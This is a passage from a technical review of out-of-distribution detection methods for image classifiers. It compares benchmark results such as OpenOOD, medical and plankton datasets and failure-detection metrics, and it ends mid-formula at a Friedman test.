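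The claims for KNN and ASH hold up well in the settings used in their papers. KNN's average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 is 27.5% on OpenOOD's ResNet-18 networks, close to the 29.2% its paper reported with the same architecture. ASH's far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K is slightly higher in OpenOOD's re-run than the average its paper reported.

ReAct also still beats energy in the re-runs, but by less than its paper reported. Wizwand's *OOD Detection on ImageNet-1K Far-OOD 1.0 (test)*, another list of results, gives exactly the same far-OOD AUROCs for MSP, energy and ReAct as OpenOOD version 1.5, and adds their false positive rates (FPR@95). Over the three far-OOD datasets, ReAct's FPR@95 is 26.3%, 12 points lower than energy's 38.4%. The ReAct paper reported a 35-point reduction on iNaturalist, one of the three.

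ODIN's published claim isn't comparable with the re-run, because the method was tuned separately for each OOD dataset and the shrunken images had artefacts that made them too easy to detect. In the re-run, ODIN scores below MSP in all four near-OOD columns and on CIFAR-10's far-OOD group.

### Counting the wins over MSP

A user who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect would want a detector that is never worse than MSP. Such detectors are rare in the main table of OpenOOD version 1.5. OpenGAN, one of the 19 detectors, has no ImageNet-1K results.

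| Column | Detectors that beat MSP | Best detector | Its lead over MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 4 of 19 | KNN | 2.61 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 6 of 19 | ViM | 2.75 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 4 of 19 | Maximum logit | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 11 of 19 | Relative Mahalanobis | 5.16 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 1 of 19 | Temperature scaling | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 10 of 19 | ASH | 3.77 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 6 of 18 | ASH | 2.15 |
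| ImageNet-1K, far | 14 of 18 | ASH | 10.51 |

Only temperature scaling beats MSP in all eight columns. None of the other 18 methods beats MSP in the near-OOD column for ImageNet-200. Temperature scaling is MSP with the logits divided by a constant, as in ODIN but without the change to the pixels. It was originally meant to make a classifier's probabilities match how often the classifier is right. Its average lead over MSP is only 0.8 points. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD group the lead is 0.06 points, while each method's standard deviation over the three networks is at least 0.25. The two scores probably rise and fall together across networks, so a lead this small could be repeatable, but it could also disappear with other training runs.

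Requiring a detector to beat MSP in all eight columns is strict and makes some detectors look worse than they are. Maximum logit beats MSP in six columns, by as much as 4.3 points, and loses the other two by about half a point each, so most users would reasonably prefer it. Energy, ReAct, ViM, KNN and relative Mahalanobis each beat MSP in five columns, and ASH does in four. Both versions of Mahalanobis, GRAM and RankFeat (which removes the strongest component of a network's features) don't beat it in any column, and neither does OpenGAN, which has results in only six.

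Detectors beat MSP in 41 of 75 far-OOD comparisons but only 15 of 75 near-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues partly attribute this difference to earlier work's focus on far-OOD data.

Retraining the classifier doesn't produce a consistent winner either. None of the 14 training methods in the table, with or without outlier images, beats MSP in every column for which it has a result. RotPred, which also trains the network to recognize how an image has been rotated, and LogitNorm, which limits the size of the logits during training, do very well on CIFAR-10, with far-OOD AUROCs of 96.6% and 96.7%. But both score below MSP on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

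### ASH and KNN change places

ASH is the best post-hoc detector on ImageNet-1K for both near-OOD and far-OOD data, but on CIFAR-10 it is more than 12 points below MSP on both. For near-OOD data, KNN is the best on CIFAR-10, 2.6 points above MSP, but is 4.9 points below MSP on ImageNet-1K. For far-OOD data on ImageNet-1K, KNN beats MSP by about five points.

Averaging over the eight columns hides most of this. ReAct has the highest average, 85.5%, followed by KNN at 85.3%, while MSP has 83.9% and ASH 82.8%. ASH averages less than MSP because it does so badly on CIFAR-10, a result that hardly matters to someone with a classifier for large photographs.

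On ImageNet-1K, the gains on far-OOD data are large enough to matter in practice. MSP puts 14.8% of ID and OOD pairs in the wrong order, compared with only 4.3% for ASH. Wizwand lists an FPR@95 of 51.5% for MSP and 16.9% for ASH-S, a version of ASH, so ASH-S accepts about a third as many OOD images as MSP. On near-OOD data, ASH reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs only from 24.0% to 21.8%.

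However, all of these ImageNet-1K scores come from one ResNet-50. Müller and Hein (2025) ran ASH-S on 44 other ImageNet networks in *Mahalanobis++*, with the same five OOD datasets. Its average FPR@95 was 90.7%, against 52.7% for MSP. On a ResNet-50 with 80.9% accuracy instead of 76.18%, the FPR@95 was 80.3% for ASH-S and 72.0% for MSP. So even among ResNet-50s, ASH's success depends on how the network was trained.

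KNN's poor near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K depends on the choice of test images. In version 1 of OpenOOD, KNN had the best near-OOD score of any post-hoc detector on ImageNet-1K, 80.8% against 69.3% for MSP. The near-OOD group in that version was Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. Zhang and colleagues moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far-OOD group, dropped the other two, and used SSB-hard and NINCO as the near-OOD group. With the same architecture, KNN went from 11.5 points above MSP to 4.9 points below it.

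The old group put MSP at a disadvantage because the images in ImageNet-O were chosen for making a ResNet-50 wrongly confident. The new group is also flawed, since many SSB-hard images contain ID objects. The two versions of the benchmark lead to opposite conclusions about whether KNN is good at "near-OOD detection on ImageNet".

### Are the re-runs fair to the methods?

Researchers who re-run other people's methods can make mistakes, and comparing the two versions of OpenOOD reveals some. The near-OOD groups for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same datasets in both versions, apart from a few removed images, and MSP's scores are similar. Several other methods' scores changed enormously:

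| Method | ID dataset | Near-OOD AUROC, version 1 | Near-OOD AUROC, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | CIFAR-10 | 86.9 | 88.03 |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 84.20 |
| Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-10 | 76.4 | 94.82 |
| MCD | CIFAR-10 | 25.7 | 91.03 |
| MSP | CIFAR-100 | 80.1 | 80.27 |
| Maximum logit | CIFAR-100 | 81.0 | 81.05 |
| Energy | CIFAR-100 | 71.3 | 80.91 |

Outlier Exposure and MCD (which trains two output branches to disagree about outliers) both learn from OOD images. In version 1, Yang, Wang and colleagues used the whole TinyImageNet training set as outliers, although it includes some ID objects. They acknowledged that most of these methods weren't tuned for such data. The CIFAR-100 classifier trained with Outlier Exposure was only 51.4% accurate, compared with 77.1% for the ordinary one, so something had clearly gone wrong. In version 1.5, which used cleaner outliers,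 the Outlier Exposure classifier was 76.8% accurate.

MCD's 25.7% is much worse than guessing, and reversing the sign of its scores would have given 74.3%. Yang, Wang and colleagues concluded from these results that extra data "seems not necessary". But in version 1.5, Outlier Exposure, which trains on extra data, has the best near-OOD score in the main table on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

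The energy result in version 1 looks like a mistake too. Energy is always close to the maximum logit, and the two detectors usually rank images almost identically. Their near-OOD scores on CIFAR-100 differ by 0.14 points in version 1.5, but they differed by 9.7 in version 1. A bad setting or an error in the code is more likely to explain that gap than a real weakness of energy. Version 1 reported energy as nearly nine points worse than MSP on this test, when it is probably slightly better.

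OpenOOD version 1.5 is more reliable, but some of its low scores may also be due to the re-run rather than the methods. In version 1.5, GRAM never beats MSP and scores at most 79.7% in any column. However, it ranks near the top in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, which uses an implementation closer to GRAM's official code.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, whose group made that version, found that only five methods reached an AUROC of 90% with any training set that had wrong labels. GRAM and the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector were two of the five. Those were the best results from many networks, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenOOD's averages. Still, it would be odd for the two methods to do so much better with worse training data unless the code or the network mattered a great deal.

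A method can also do worse on a network it wasn't designed for. MOS trains a network to sort classes into groups before telling them apart, and is meant for datasets with very many classes. HyperAI lists a published AUROC of 90.1% on ImageNet-1K with a large network called BiT-S-R101x1. Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 instead and measured 82.8% on far-OOD data, below MSP. The fine-tuned network was also a less accurate classifier than the original (72.8% against 76.2%). On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, MOS scored 71.5% and 76.4%. These results are useful to someone with a ResNet-50 or a ten-class problem, but they don't refute the original claim.

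Small differences in how a method is run can change its score by more than the gains reported in later papers. OpenOOD version 1.5 lists ASH at 95.74% on far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, while Wizwand lists ASH-S at 96.47% and its successor SCALE at 96.53%. SCALE's lead is 0.79 points over OpenOOD's ASH result but only 0.06 over ASH-S.

Tuning results also depend on which values researchers try. For temperature scaling, Yang, Wang and colleagues tried only 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, so they would have missed a best value of 2 or 3. Automatic tuning is also off by default in OpenOOD's code, according to GitPedia. Zhang and colleagues tuned the detectors on validation images, but other researchers who use the code without turning tuning on will test them at their default settings.

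Poor implementation is a less convincing explanation for the losses of ReAct, KNN and ViM. Zhang's co-authors include Yiyou Sun, who led the ReAct and KNN papers, Haoqi Wang, who led the ViM paper, and Yixuan Li, who co-wrote the ODIN, energy, ReAct and KNN papers. They had good reason to want these methods run properly, yet each of them still loses to MSP somewhere in the benchmark. No author of the Mahalanobis or GRAM papers was on the team, so mistakes in implementing those methods were less likely to be noticed. This doesn't show that the team treated them unfairly, since ASH's authors weren't involved either and ASH does very well on ImageNet-1K.

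### The fall and recovery of the Mahalanobis detector

The Mahalanobis detector has had the most varied results of any well-known method. In 2018, Lee and colleagues tested it with two networks and three ID datasets, using three OOD datasets for each ID dataset. It beat both MSP and ODIN in all 18 combinations. In version 1.5 of OpenOOD, neither form of the detector beats MSP in any of the eight results columns.

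Part of the original lead came from tuning. Lee and colleagues fitted the weights of the different layers on images from the same OOD dataset they tested on. They also tried fitting them on adversarial images, which requires no OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and a ResNet-34, this reduced the average AUROC from 98.3% to 84.9%. MSP had 77.5%, so the Mahalanobis detector still won, but its lead fell from about 21 points to 7. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and SVHN as the OOD dataset, the drop was smaller, from 99.1% to 95.5%.

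The test images may have helped too. Lee and colleagues found that early layers of the network often separated LSUN and TinyImageNet from CIFAR-10 better than the final features did. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, so they could have picked up artefacts from shrinking the images. OpenOOD leaves out the versions of these datasets with obvious artefacts, and there the multi-layer detector does worse than the single-layer one in every column. This could also be because the fitted weights suit the validation images but fail on other datasets.

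The single-layer detector, which needs no tuning, gives results that depend strongly on the ID dataset. On CIFAR-10, it scores 3.8 points below MSP on near-OOD data and 1.0 point below on far-OOD data. On the other three benchmarks, which have 100 to 1,000 classes, it scores about 21 points below MSP on near-OOD data and 8 to 15 points below on far-OOD data.

Even this large drop depends on the test images. In OpenOOD version 1, the far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K consisted of textures, handwritten digits and house numbers, and Mahalanobis scored 94.0% against MSP's 86.2%. Version 1.5 keeps the textures but replaces the digits and house numbers with ordinary photographs, and Mahalanobis scores 74.3% against MSP's 85.2%.

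The features themselves still contain useful information. Relative Mahalanobis, which dates from 2021, uses the same features but also computes each image's distance $d_0(x)$ from the training data as a whole. If $d_c(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, the score is

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = d_0(x) - \min_c d_c(x).$$

This change raises the near-OOD AUROC by 21.5 points on CIFAR-100, 20.6 on ImageNet-200 and 21.6 on ImageNet-1K. On all three, the new score is above MSP's or within a point of it.

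Müller and Hein explain the detector's failures differently, by the length of the feature vectors. The Mahalanobis formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud and gives all the clouds the same shape. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the squared lengths of vectors drawn from such a cloud should nearly all be close to

$$\|\mu_c\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the class mean and $\Sigma$ the shared covariance matrix. In a SwinV2-B, an accurate transformer, the actual lengths varied far more than this, both within classes and between them. Images with short feature vectors tended to get ID-like scores and images with long ones OOD-like scores, whichever group they belonged to.

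To test this directly, Müller and Hein multiplied the feature vectors of OOD images by a constant $\alpha$ and left the ID images unchanged. The detector caught every OOD image at $\alpha = 2$ and accepted every one as ID at $\alpha = 0.5$. It still accepted them all at $\alpha = 0$, where every OOD image has the same all-zero features.

The formula shows how this can happen. The squared distance from a scaled vector $\alpha h$ to a class mean is

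$$(\alpha h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\alpha h - \mu_c),$$

which becomes $\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$ when $\alpha = 0$. For training images, the average squared distance to their own class mean is exactly the number of features, which is 1,024 for the SwinV2-B. An ordinary ID image is therefore a long way from its class mean. If $\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$ is smaller than the acceptance threshold for even one class, a vector of zeros passes as a normal member of that class.

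This also helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors accept plain black or grey images, which cause little activity in a network and often have short feature vectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of simple synthetic images and counted a detector as failing a set if it accepted at least 10% of the images. The original Mahalanobis detector failed 10 sets with a SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP-based transformer.

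Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to length 1, as KNN does, before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distances. Multiplying $h$ by a positive constant therefore doesn't change the score. The new version failed none of the 17 synthetic sets on the three networks whose results Müller and Hein highlight. The method has no settings to tune, so it can't gain an advantage from a larger search. The table gives FPR@95 averaged over OpenOOD's five datasets for ImageNet-1K.

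| Network | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 43.4 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" recipe, pretrained | 46.5 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| ResNet-50, 80.9% accuracy | 72.0 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| Average over 44 networks | 52.7 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

Scaling the features helps on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions are transformers trained with "augreg", a particular combination of augmentation and regularization. Their feature vectors already have similar lengths, so Müller and Hein's explanation correctly predicts that scaling would help them little.

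The third exception is the more accurate ResNet-50. There, scaling reduces the near-OOD FPR@95 from 75.5% to 65.4% but raises the far-OOD rate from 32.2% to 43.0%. The overall average gets worse because three of the five datasets are far-OOD. The result would be almost a tie if the two groups had equal weight.

In the same results, the original Mahalanobis detector, without any scaling, has a lower average FPR@95 than MSP on 41 of the 44 networks. OpenOOD's main table reports AUROC instead, but the OOD datasets are the same, so much of the detector's failure on ImageNet-1K probably comes from the one ResNet-50 that OpenOOD used. Mahalanobis++ has a lower average FPR@95 than MSP on all 44 networks, and on 43 of them for near-OOD data alone. In OpenOOD's table, only temperature scaling beats MSP as consistently, but that table compares methods across ID datasets, whereas Müller and Hein compared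 them across networks.

Mahalanobis++ won in its own paper, but the choice of networks may have favoured it. More than half were pretrained on larger image collections, and feature-based detectors tend to do well on such networks. Only four were ResNets. On CIFAR-100, the gain was large for pretrained transformers but smaller for a ResNet-18, where FPR@95 fell from 79.5% to 72.9%, compared with 80.6% for MSP.

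Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests on Fi-ImageNet-1k provide some independent support for Mahalanobis++, since its relative version beat every detector outside the Mahalanobis family on six of their eight networks. But the 44 networks Müller and Hein tested don't include the ResNet-50 with 76.18% accuracy, on which the original Mahalanobis detector did badly in OpenOOD. OpenOOD's list of supported methods didn't include Mahalanobis++ in June 2026.

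## Re-comparisons on other data and other definitions of success

Most of the rankings so far come from everyday photographs, and they mostly don't carry over to medical images. The comparisons so far also define success as separating OOD inputs from ID ones. Many users care more about whether the classifier's answer is wrong, and judging detectors by that standard can change which ones look good.

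### Tumour slides, surgery videos and brain scans

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, extended OpenOOD's code to medical images. They ran 24 post-hoc detectors on three benchmarks, which draw on 14 datasets and use one classifier each:

- **MIDOG** has small crops from microscope slides of tumours. The classifier separates dividing cells from look-alikes and from everything else. The near-OOD crops come from other kinds of tumour, in people and dogs.
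- **PhaKIR** has frames from videos of gallbladder removal, and the classifier names the instrument in view, if there is one. The near-OOD frames show other instruments, some of them in other kinds of operation.
- **OASIS-3** has MRI brain scans, which the classifier sorts into healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. The near-OOD scans show strokes and brain tumours, or are CT scans instead of MRI.

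The table gives near-OOD AUROCs for nine of the 24 detectors.

| Detector | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Average | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.84 | 97.11 | 99.46 | 96.14 | 1 |
| ViM | 62.67 | 81.14 | 98.40 | 80.74 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 63.21 | 76.48 | 96.15 | 78.61 | 4 |
| KNN | 61.63 | 55.44 | 97.66 | 71.58 | 5 |
| ReAct | 57.40 | 48.38 | 70.23 | 58.67 | 11 |
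| ASH | 56.02 | 40.17 | 76.52 | 57.57 | 12 |
| MSP | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 | 53.19 | 17 |
| Temperature scaling | 56.05 | 48.73 | 53.50 | 52.76 | 19 |
| Energy | 56.85 | 40.18 | 49.39 | 48.81 | 22 |

This ranking is nearly the reverse of OpenOOD's on ImageNet-1K, where ASH and ReAct do well on near-OOD data and the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector does no better than guessing.

Gutbrod and colleagues report nine results per detector, because each benchmark has a near-OOD group, a far-OOD group, and a group of ID classes with a changed appearance. Six detectors beat MSP in all nine: both forms of Mahalanobis, ViM, ViM's residual on its own, KNN, and SHE, which compares an image's features with stored patterns. But MSP is much easier to beat here than in OpenOOD, because its near-OOD average is barely above guessing.

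The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector's first place is also less impressive than it looks. Gutbrod and colleagues fitted its layer weights on validation images from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images. The early layers it uses can also pick up a different scanner or stain. It separates ID from OOD almost perfectly on a MIDOG group with a new tumour type, species and scanner, but does much worse on one with a new tumour type and the same scanner and laboratory as the training data. Gutbrod and colleagues mark its results as potentially misleading. A hospital could use it to catch slides from the wrong scanner, but shouldn't rely on it to detect an unfamiliar disease.

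That leaves ViM as the best of the rest, and on MIDOG it manages only 62.7%.

Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based detectors do well because medical images vary less than photographs and have fewer classes. The pixel intensities in MIDOG and PhaKIR have a standard deviation of about 0.15, compared with 0.23 for ImageNet-1K, and the three classifiers have two to seven classes. The explanation about class count fits OpenOOD's results, in which KNN and ViM lead on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. But the medical classifiers also started from pretrained weights, which tend to suit feature-based detectors, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

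The reason the output-based detectors fail is clearer. The PhaKIR classifier's average confidence is 79% when it labels an ID image "grasper" and 94% when it gives the same label to frames of robotic surgery on pigs. It seems to use "grasper" for any instrument that doesn't clearly belong to another class.

The medical benchmarks also treat changes in appearance differently. Under OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, a detector should accept a known class that looks different, but Gutbrod and colleagues want it flagged because a medical classifier may not work well on images from a new scanner. On OASIS-3, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector gives every scan from a withheld scanner, or with a different MRI setting, a more OOD-like score than every ordinary ID scan. Its AUROC is therefore 100%, but the same behaviour would count as a complete failure under the full-spectrum rule.

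### Plankton on nine networks

Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, tested 22 post-hoc detectors on images from a bay near Shenzhen. They treated 54 categories of plankton as ID and 26 others as near-OOD. One far-OOD group contains things an underwater camera picks up in practice, such as bubbles, fish eggs and broken limbs, and another contains standard datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They trained nine architectures three times each and found that ViM performed best overall.

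The main tables give each detector the architecture on which it had the best test AUROC. This is another form of choosing on the test data, and a user who has already settled on a network doesn't get that choice. Fortunately, Han and colleagues also report every architecture separately:

| Architecture | Best detector, near-OOD | ViM | MSP | Best detector, bubbles and particles | ViM | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
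| ResNet-18 | DICE, 95.09 | 91.94 | 93.87 | ViM | 94.92 | 92.79 |
| ResNet-50 | KNN, 94.85 | 94.01 | 93.39 | ViM | 97.02 | 92.22 |
| ResNet-101 | GEN, 94.55 | 93.92 | 93.50 | ViM | 96.63 | 91.67 |
| ResNet-152 | KNN, 94.62 | 93.61 | 93.43 | ViM | 97.28 | 92.14 |
| DenseNet-121 | ViM | 96.05 | 94.41 | ViM | 97.41 | 92.04 |
| DenseNet-169 | ViM | 96.26 | 94.37 | ViM | 97.56 | 93.00 |
| DenseNet-201 | ViM | 95.87 | 94.11 | ViM | 97.57 | 93.54 |
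| SE-ResNeXt-50 | GEN, 95.15 | 94.45 | 94.01 | ViM | 97.13 | 91.90 |
| ViT | Relation, 88.67 | 86.82 | 83.92 | fDBD, 90.63 | 83.12 | 84.63 |

ViM comes first on bubbles and particles with all eight convolutional networks, beating the runner-up by 0.9 to 2.5 points. It loses with the vision transformer, which Han and colleagues trained from scratch and which is the least accurate classifier.

ViM's near-OOD win depends on the DenseNets. Averaged over all nine architectures, ViM has 93.7%, behind fDBD, KNN and GEN, a score that uses the whole set of softmax probabilities and has 94.0%. These gaps are small, and any of the four would be a reasonable choice for spotting unfamiliar plankton.

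ASH does badly again, with a near-OOD AUROC of 54.0% on the plankton ResNet-50, almost 40 points below MSP's. Yet it leads on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K network, which is also a ResNet-50.

OpenMax's rank in the plankton results also depends heavily on which version of FPR@95 is used. OpenMax is an older method that adjusts the class probabilities to make room for an "unknown" class. When the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, it also accepts 89.0% of near-OOD images, the second-worst result of the 22 methods. When the threshold instead catches 95% of OOD images, it wrongly flags only 17.3% of ID images, the third-best result. Han and colleagues note that plankton researchers mostly use the first version, because images of the important species are rare and losing them is a serious problem.

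### Text, and models that match images to text

The evidence for text is thinner. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested BART, a language model, after training it on sentence pairs from Multi-NLI to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ID pairs, at which random scores would also accept 95% of pairs from any other dataset. Every uncertainty-based detector they tried accepted more than 95% of the pairs from SNLI and more than 92% of those from QNLI, two other datasets.

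However, SNLI is a questionable test of OOD detection. It uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so by the class-based definition its pairs are ID with a change of style, and a detector may be right to accept them. QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may contain the answer, is a fairer test. The experiment shows that output-based scores can fail on text, but it doesn't establish a ranking of detectors, because it covers only one model and leaves out feature-based detectors, which were more stable than MSP in Szyc and colleagues' small test on news articles.

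For CLIP, the comparison by De la Jara and colleagues is broader, but its winner depends on the choice of average.

### Will the classifier be wrong?

One of PhaKIR's far-OOD sets contains 1,000 images of bowel polyps, only ten of which show a surgical instrument. The classifier tends to label such images "no instrument" with high confidence, so MSP accepts them, which the benchmark counts as an error. But that label is correct for the 990 images without an instrument. A surgeon might still want a warning that the camera is pointed at the wrong organ, but someone who only wants to catch wrong answers would not need those 990 images rejected.

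*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) introduced a benchmark called FD-Shifts that tests for wrong answers directly. It uses the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that a detector accepts, and risk is the share of those accepted inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose that $n$ inputs are sorted from the most to the least acceptable, and that $e_i$ is 1 if the classifier gets input $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. The risk after accepting $k$ inputs, and the approximate area under the curve (AURC), are

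$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i, \qquad \text{AURC} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k.$$

Lower is better. As an invented example, take three ID images that the classifier gets right, one ID image that it gets wrong, and one OOD image, which it can only get wrong. Two detectors accept them in different orders:

| Coverage | Detector C accepts | Risk | Detector D accepts | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
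| 20% | ID, right | 0% | ID, right | 0% |
| 40% | ID, wrong | 50% | ID, right | 0% |
| 60% | ID, right | 33% | ID, right | 0% |
| 80% | ID, right | 25% | OOD | 25% |
| 100% | OOD | 40% | ID, wrong | 40% |
| AURC | | 30% | | 13% |

Detector C has an AUROC of 100% for OOD detection because it accepts the OOD image last. Detector D has an AUROC of 75%, but its AURC is much better because it accepts both of the classifier's mistakes last.

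At full coverage, the risk is the classifier's error rate, so AURC gets worse if a method makes the classifier less accurate. This makes AURC useful for judging methods that retrain the network, since the usual AUROC doesn't directly penalize lost accuracy. For the same reason, we can learn little about a detector on one network from an AURC measured on another.

On FD-Shifts, none of the methods tested beat MSP across a realistic range of causes of failure, and the common OOD detectors were relevant only for a narrow range of shifts. This is a strong result for such a simple baseline, though the comparison is from 2022 and predates newer methods such as Mahalanobis++.

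A plausible reason MSP does well on this test is that it tends to give low scores to ID images that the classifier gets wrong. This lowers its standard AUROC, but it is what a user wants when the aim is to catch wrong answers.

### Six monitors under both questions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, scored the same six detectors, which they call monitors, on both questions. Four use the class outputs: MSP, energy, and each of these combined with ReAct. The other two, Mahalanobis and Outside-the-Box, use features. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the training features and flags anything outside them.

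Guérin and colleagues paired each of three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine OOD datasets: three with new classes, three with changes to the ID images (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three with adversarial attacks. Testing each pair with two architectures, a DenseNet and a ResNet, gave 54 scenarios.

They first considered an ideal detector that flags every OOD input and no ID input. Even on the new-class datasets, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because classifiers also make mistakes on ID images. If a share $q$ of inputs belongs to new classes and the classifier's ID accuracy is $a$, the share of errors that an ideal OOD detector catches is

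$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)(1-a)}.$$

Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on ID inputs, and every prediction it makes on an OOD input counts as an error. If a test set has equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, 95% of the classifier's errors come from OOD inputs. If only 1% of inputs are OOD, which is closer to many real uses, that share falls to 17%. A benchmark with a large OOD test set can therefore make OOD detection look much more important for safety than it would be in use.

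Guérin and colleagues then compared each pair of monitors over the 54 scenarios with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one method's scores are consistently higher than another's. The results depended on whether the task was to catch the classifier's errors or to catch OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but the share of OOD inputs it caught didn't stand out. The benefit of adding ReAct was also clearer for catching errors.

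Some of this may come from how the thresholds were set. Outside-the-Box has no threshold to choose, while each of the other monitors used the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances catching bad inputs against avoiding false alarms. A monitor can always catch more errors by flagging more inputs, so Outside-the-Box isn't the best monitor overall just because it caught the largest share of errors. AURC avoids this problem because it covers every threshold.

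The choice of OOD data matters too. In 36 of the 54 scenarios, the OOD images are altered versions of ID images, which the classifier may still get right. A ResNet-34 still classifies 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at the brightness change used in the experiments. A perfect OOD detector would reject these correctly classified images, while a perfect error detector would accept them. The two tasks are much closer for new classes, where every OOD input is an error. Because the tests pool all 54 scenarios, they don't show how much the order of the methods would change for new classes alone.

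### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues make a more general objection. They argue that a classifier trained only on ID classes is the wrong tool for OOD detection, however good the score computed from it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. **The task is to tell whether an input comes from a different distribution.** For new classes, this means recognizing that none of the known labels applies.
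2. **A classifier has no reason to learn features that don't help it separate its own classes.** Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7% on dogs.
3. **Distance from the training features is a different quantity.** Even if the features do contain a useful difference, the detector can't tell which directions matter. Choosing the directions with the help of OOD images raised Mahalanobis's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.
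4. **Uncertainty between known labels is also a different quantity.** A photograph that contains several ID objects can make a classifier uncertain even though the photograph is ID. On such photographs, output-based detectors had an AUROC of only about 60% against ImageNet-OOD. A classifier can also be confident about a class it has never seen.
5. **The usual remedies leave the mismatch in place.** Combining features with outputs doesn't help when both lack the necessary information. An extra "unknown" class works only if the training outliers resemble the test ones. Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks as ID data accumulate, although new classes are no less likely to turn up.

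They conclude that the problem has no simple fix.

The second premise is convincing, but the example is extreme. A network that only has to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks needs to learn very little about animals, while one with a thousand classes has to learn far more. Li and colleagues themselves report that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection.

One of their examples for the fourth premise is weak. They report that output-based detectors do no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures when ImageNet-1K is the ID dataset. But many of those images show zebras, which are an ID class, so high confidence is often correct.

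Their claim that some of the error is irreducible also needs qualifying. They estimate this error by training a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images and measuring how far its AUROC falls short of 100%. For the largest network, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the shortfall on ImageNet-OOD is more than five points. But the best achievable AUROC could be higher than this estimate implies, because KNN and Mahalanobis can separate the images with curved boundaries and a linear classifier can't. A detector with an AUROC in the low nineties would also still be useful for many purposes.

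The main reply to the argument is that a detector can measure the wrong quantity and still be useful if that quantity usually differs between ID and OOD inputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods sometimes get reasonable benchmark results. On the plankton DenseNet-201, ViM accepts 13.8% of bubbles and particles, while MSP accepts 37.3%, so a biologist using ViM would have far fewer pictures of debris to sort through. Even Outlier Exposure, one of the remedies that Li and colleagues criticize, improved detection on most of the new-class datasets in their own test, but it also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ID classes with a changed appearance by more than 10 points.

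Guérin and colleagues accept proxies in principle, but argue that they are unnecessary when the real target is easy to measure. Success at catching wrong answers usually is easy to measure, because anyone with labelled test images can count the classifier's errors. Success at detecting new classes is harder to measure. A laboratory can test how well ViM rejects bubbles because it has pictures of them, but it has no pictures of a species that nobody has collected yet. If the classifier's features happen to place that species among the known ones, as they placed dogs among cats, a good score on bubbles won't reveal the problem.

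## Statistical tests of the ranking and attempts to predict it

Averaging scores over datasets always puts one detector first, even if chance could easily have produced the order. The table shows an invented comparison of three detectors in four settings. Each cell gives an AUROC, with the detector's rank in brackets.

| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 (1) | 86 (2) | 85 (3) |
| 2 | 90 (1) | 83 (3) | 84 (2) |
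| 3 | 88 (2) | 89 (1) | 87 (3) |
| 4 | 80 (3) | 82 (1) | 81 (2) |
| Average | 87.5 (1.75) | 85.0 (1.75) | 84.25 (2.5) |

A leads B by 2.5 points on average, which would look good in a paper, but the lead comes entirely from settings 1 and 2. B wins the other two, and A and B have the same average rank.

### A Friedman test

The Friedman test measures how far the average ranks are from being equal. For $k$ detectors in $N$ settings, where detector $j$ has an average rank of $\bar R_j$, the statistic is

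$$Q = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_j \bar R_j^2 - 3N(k+1).$$

In the example, this gives

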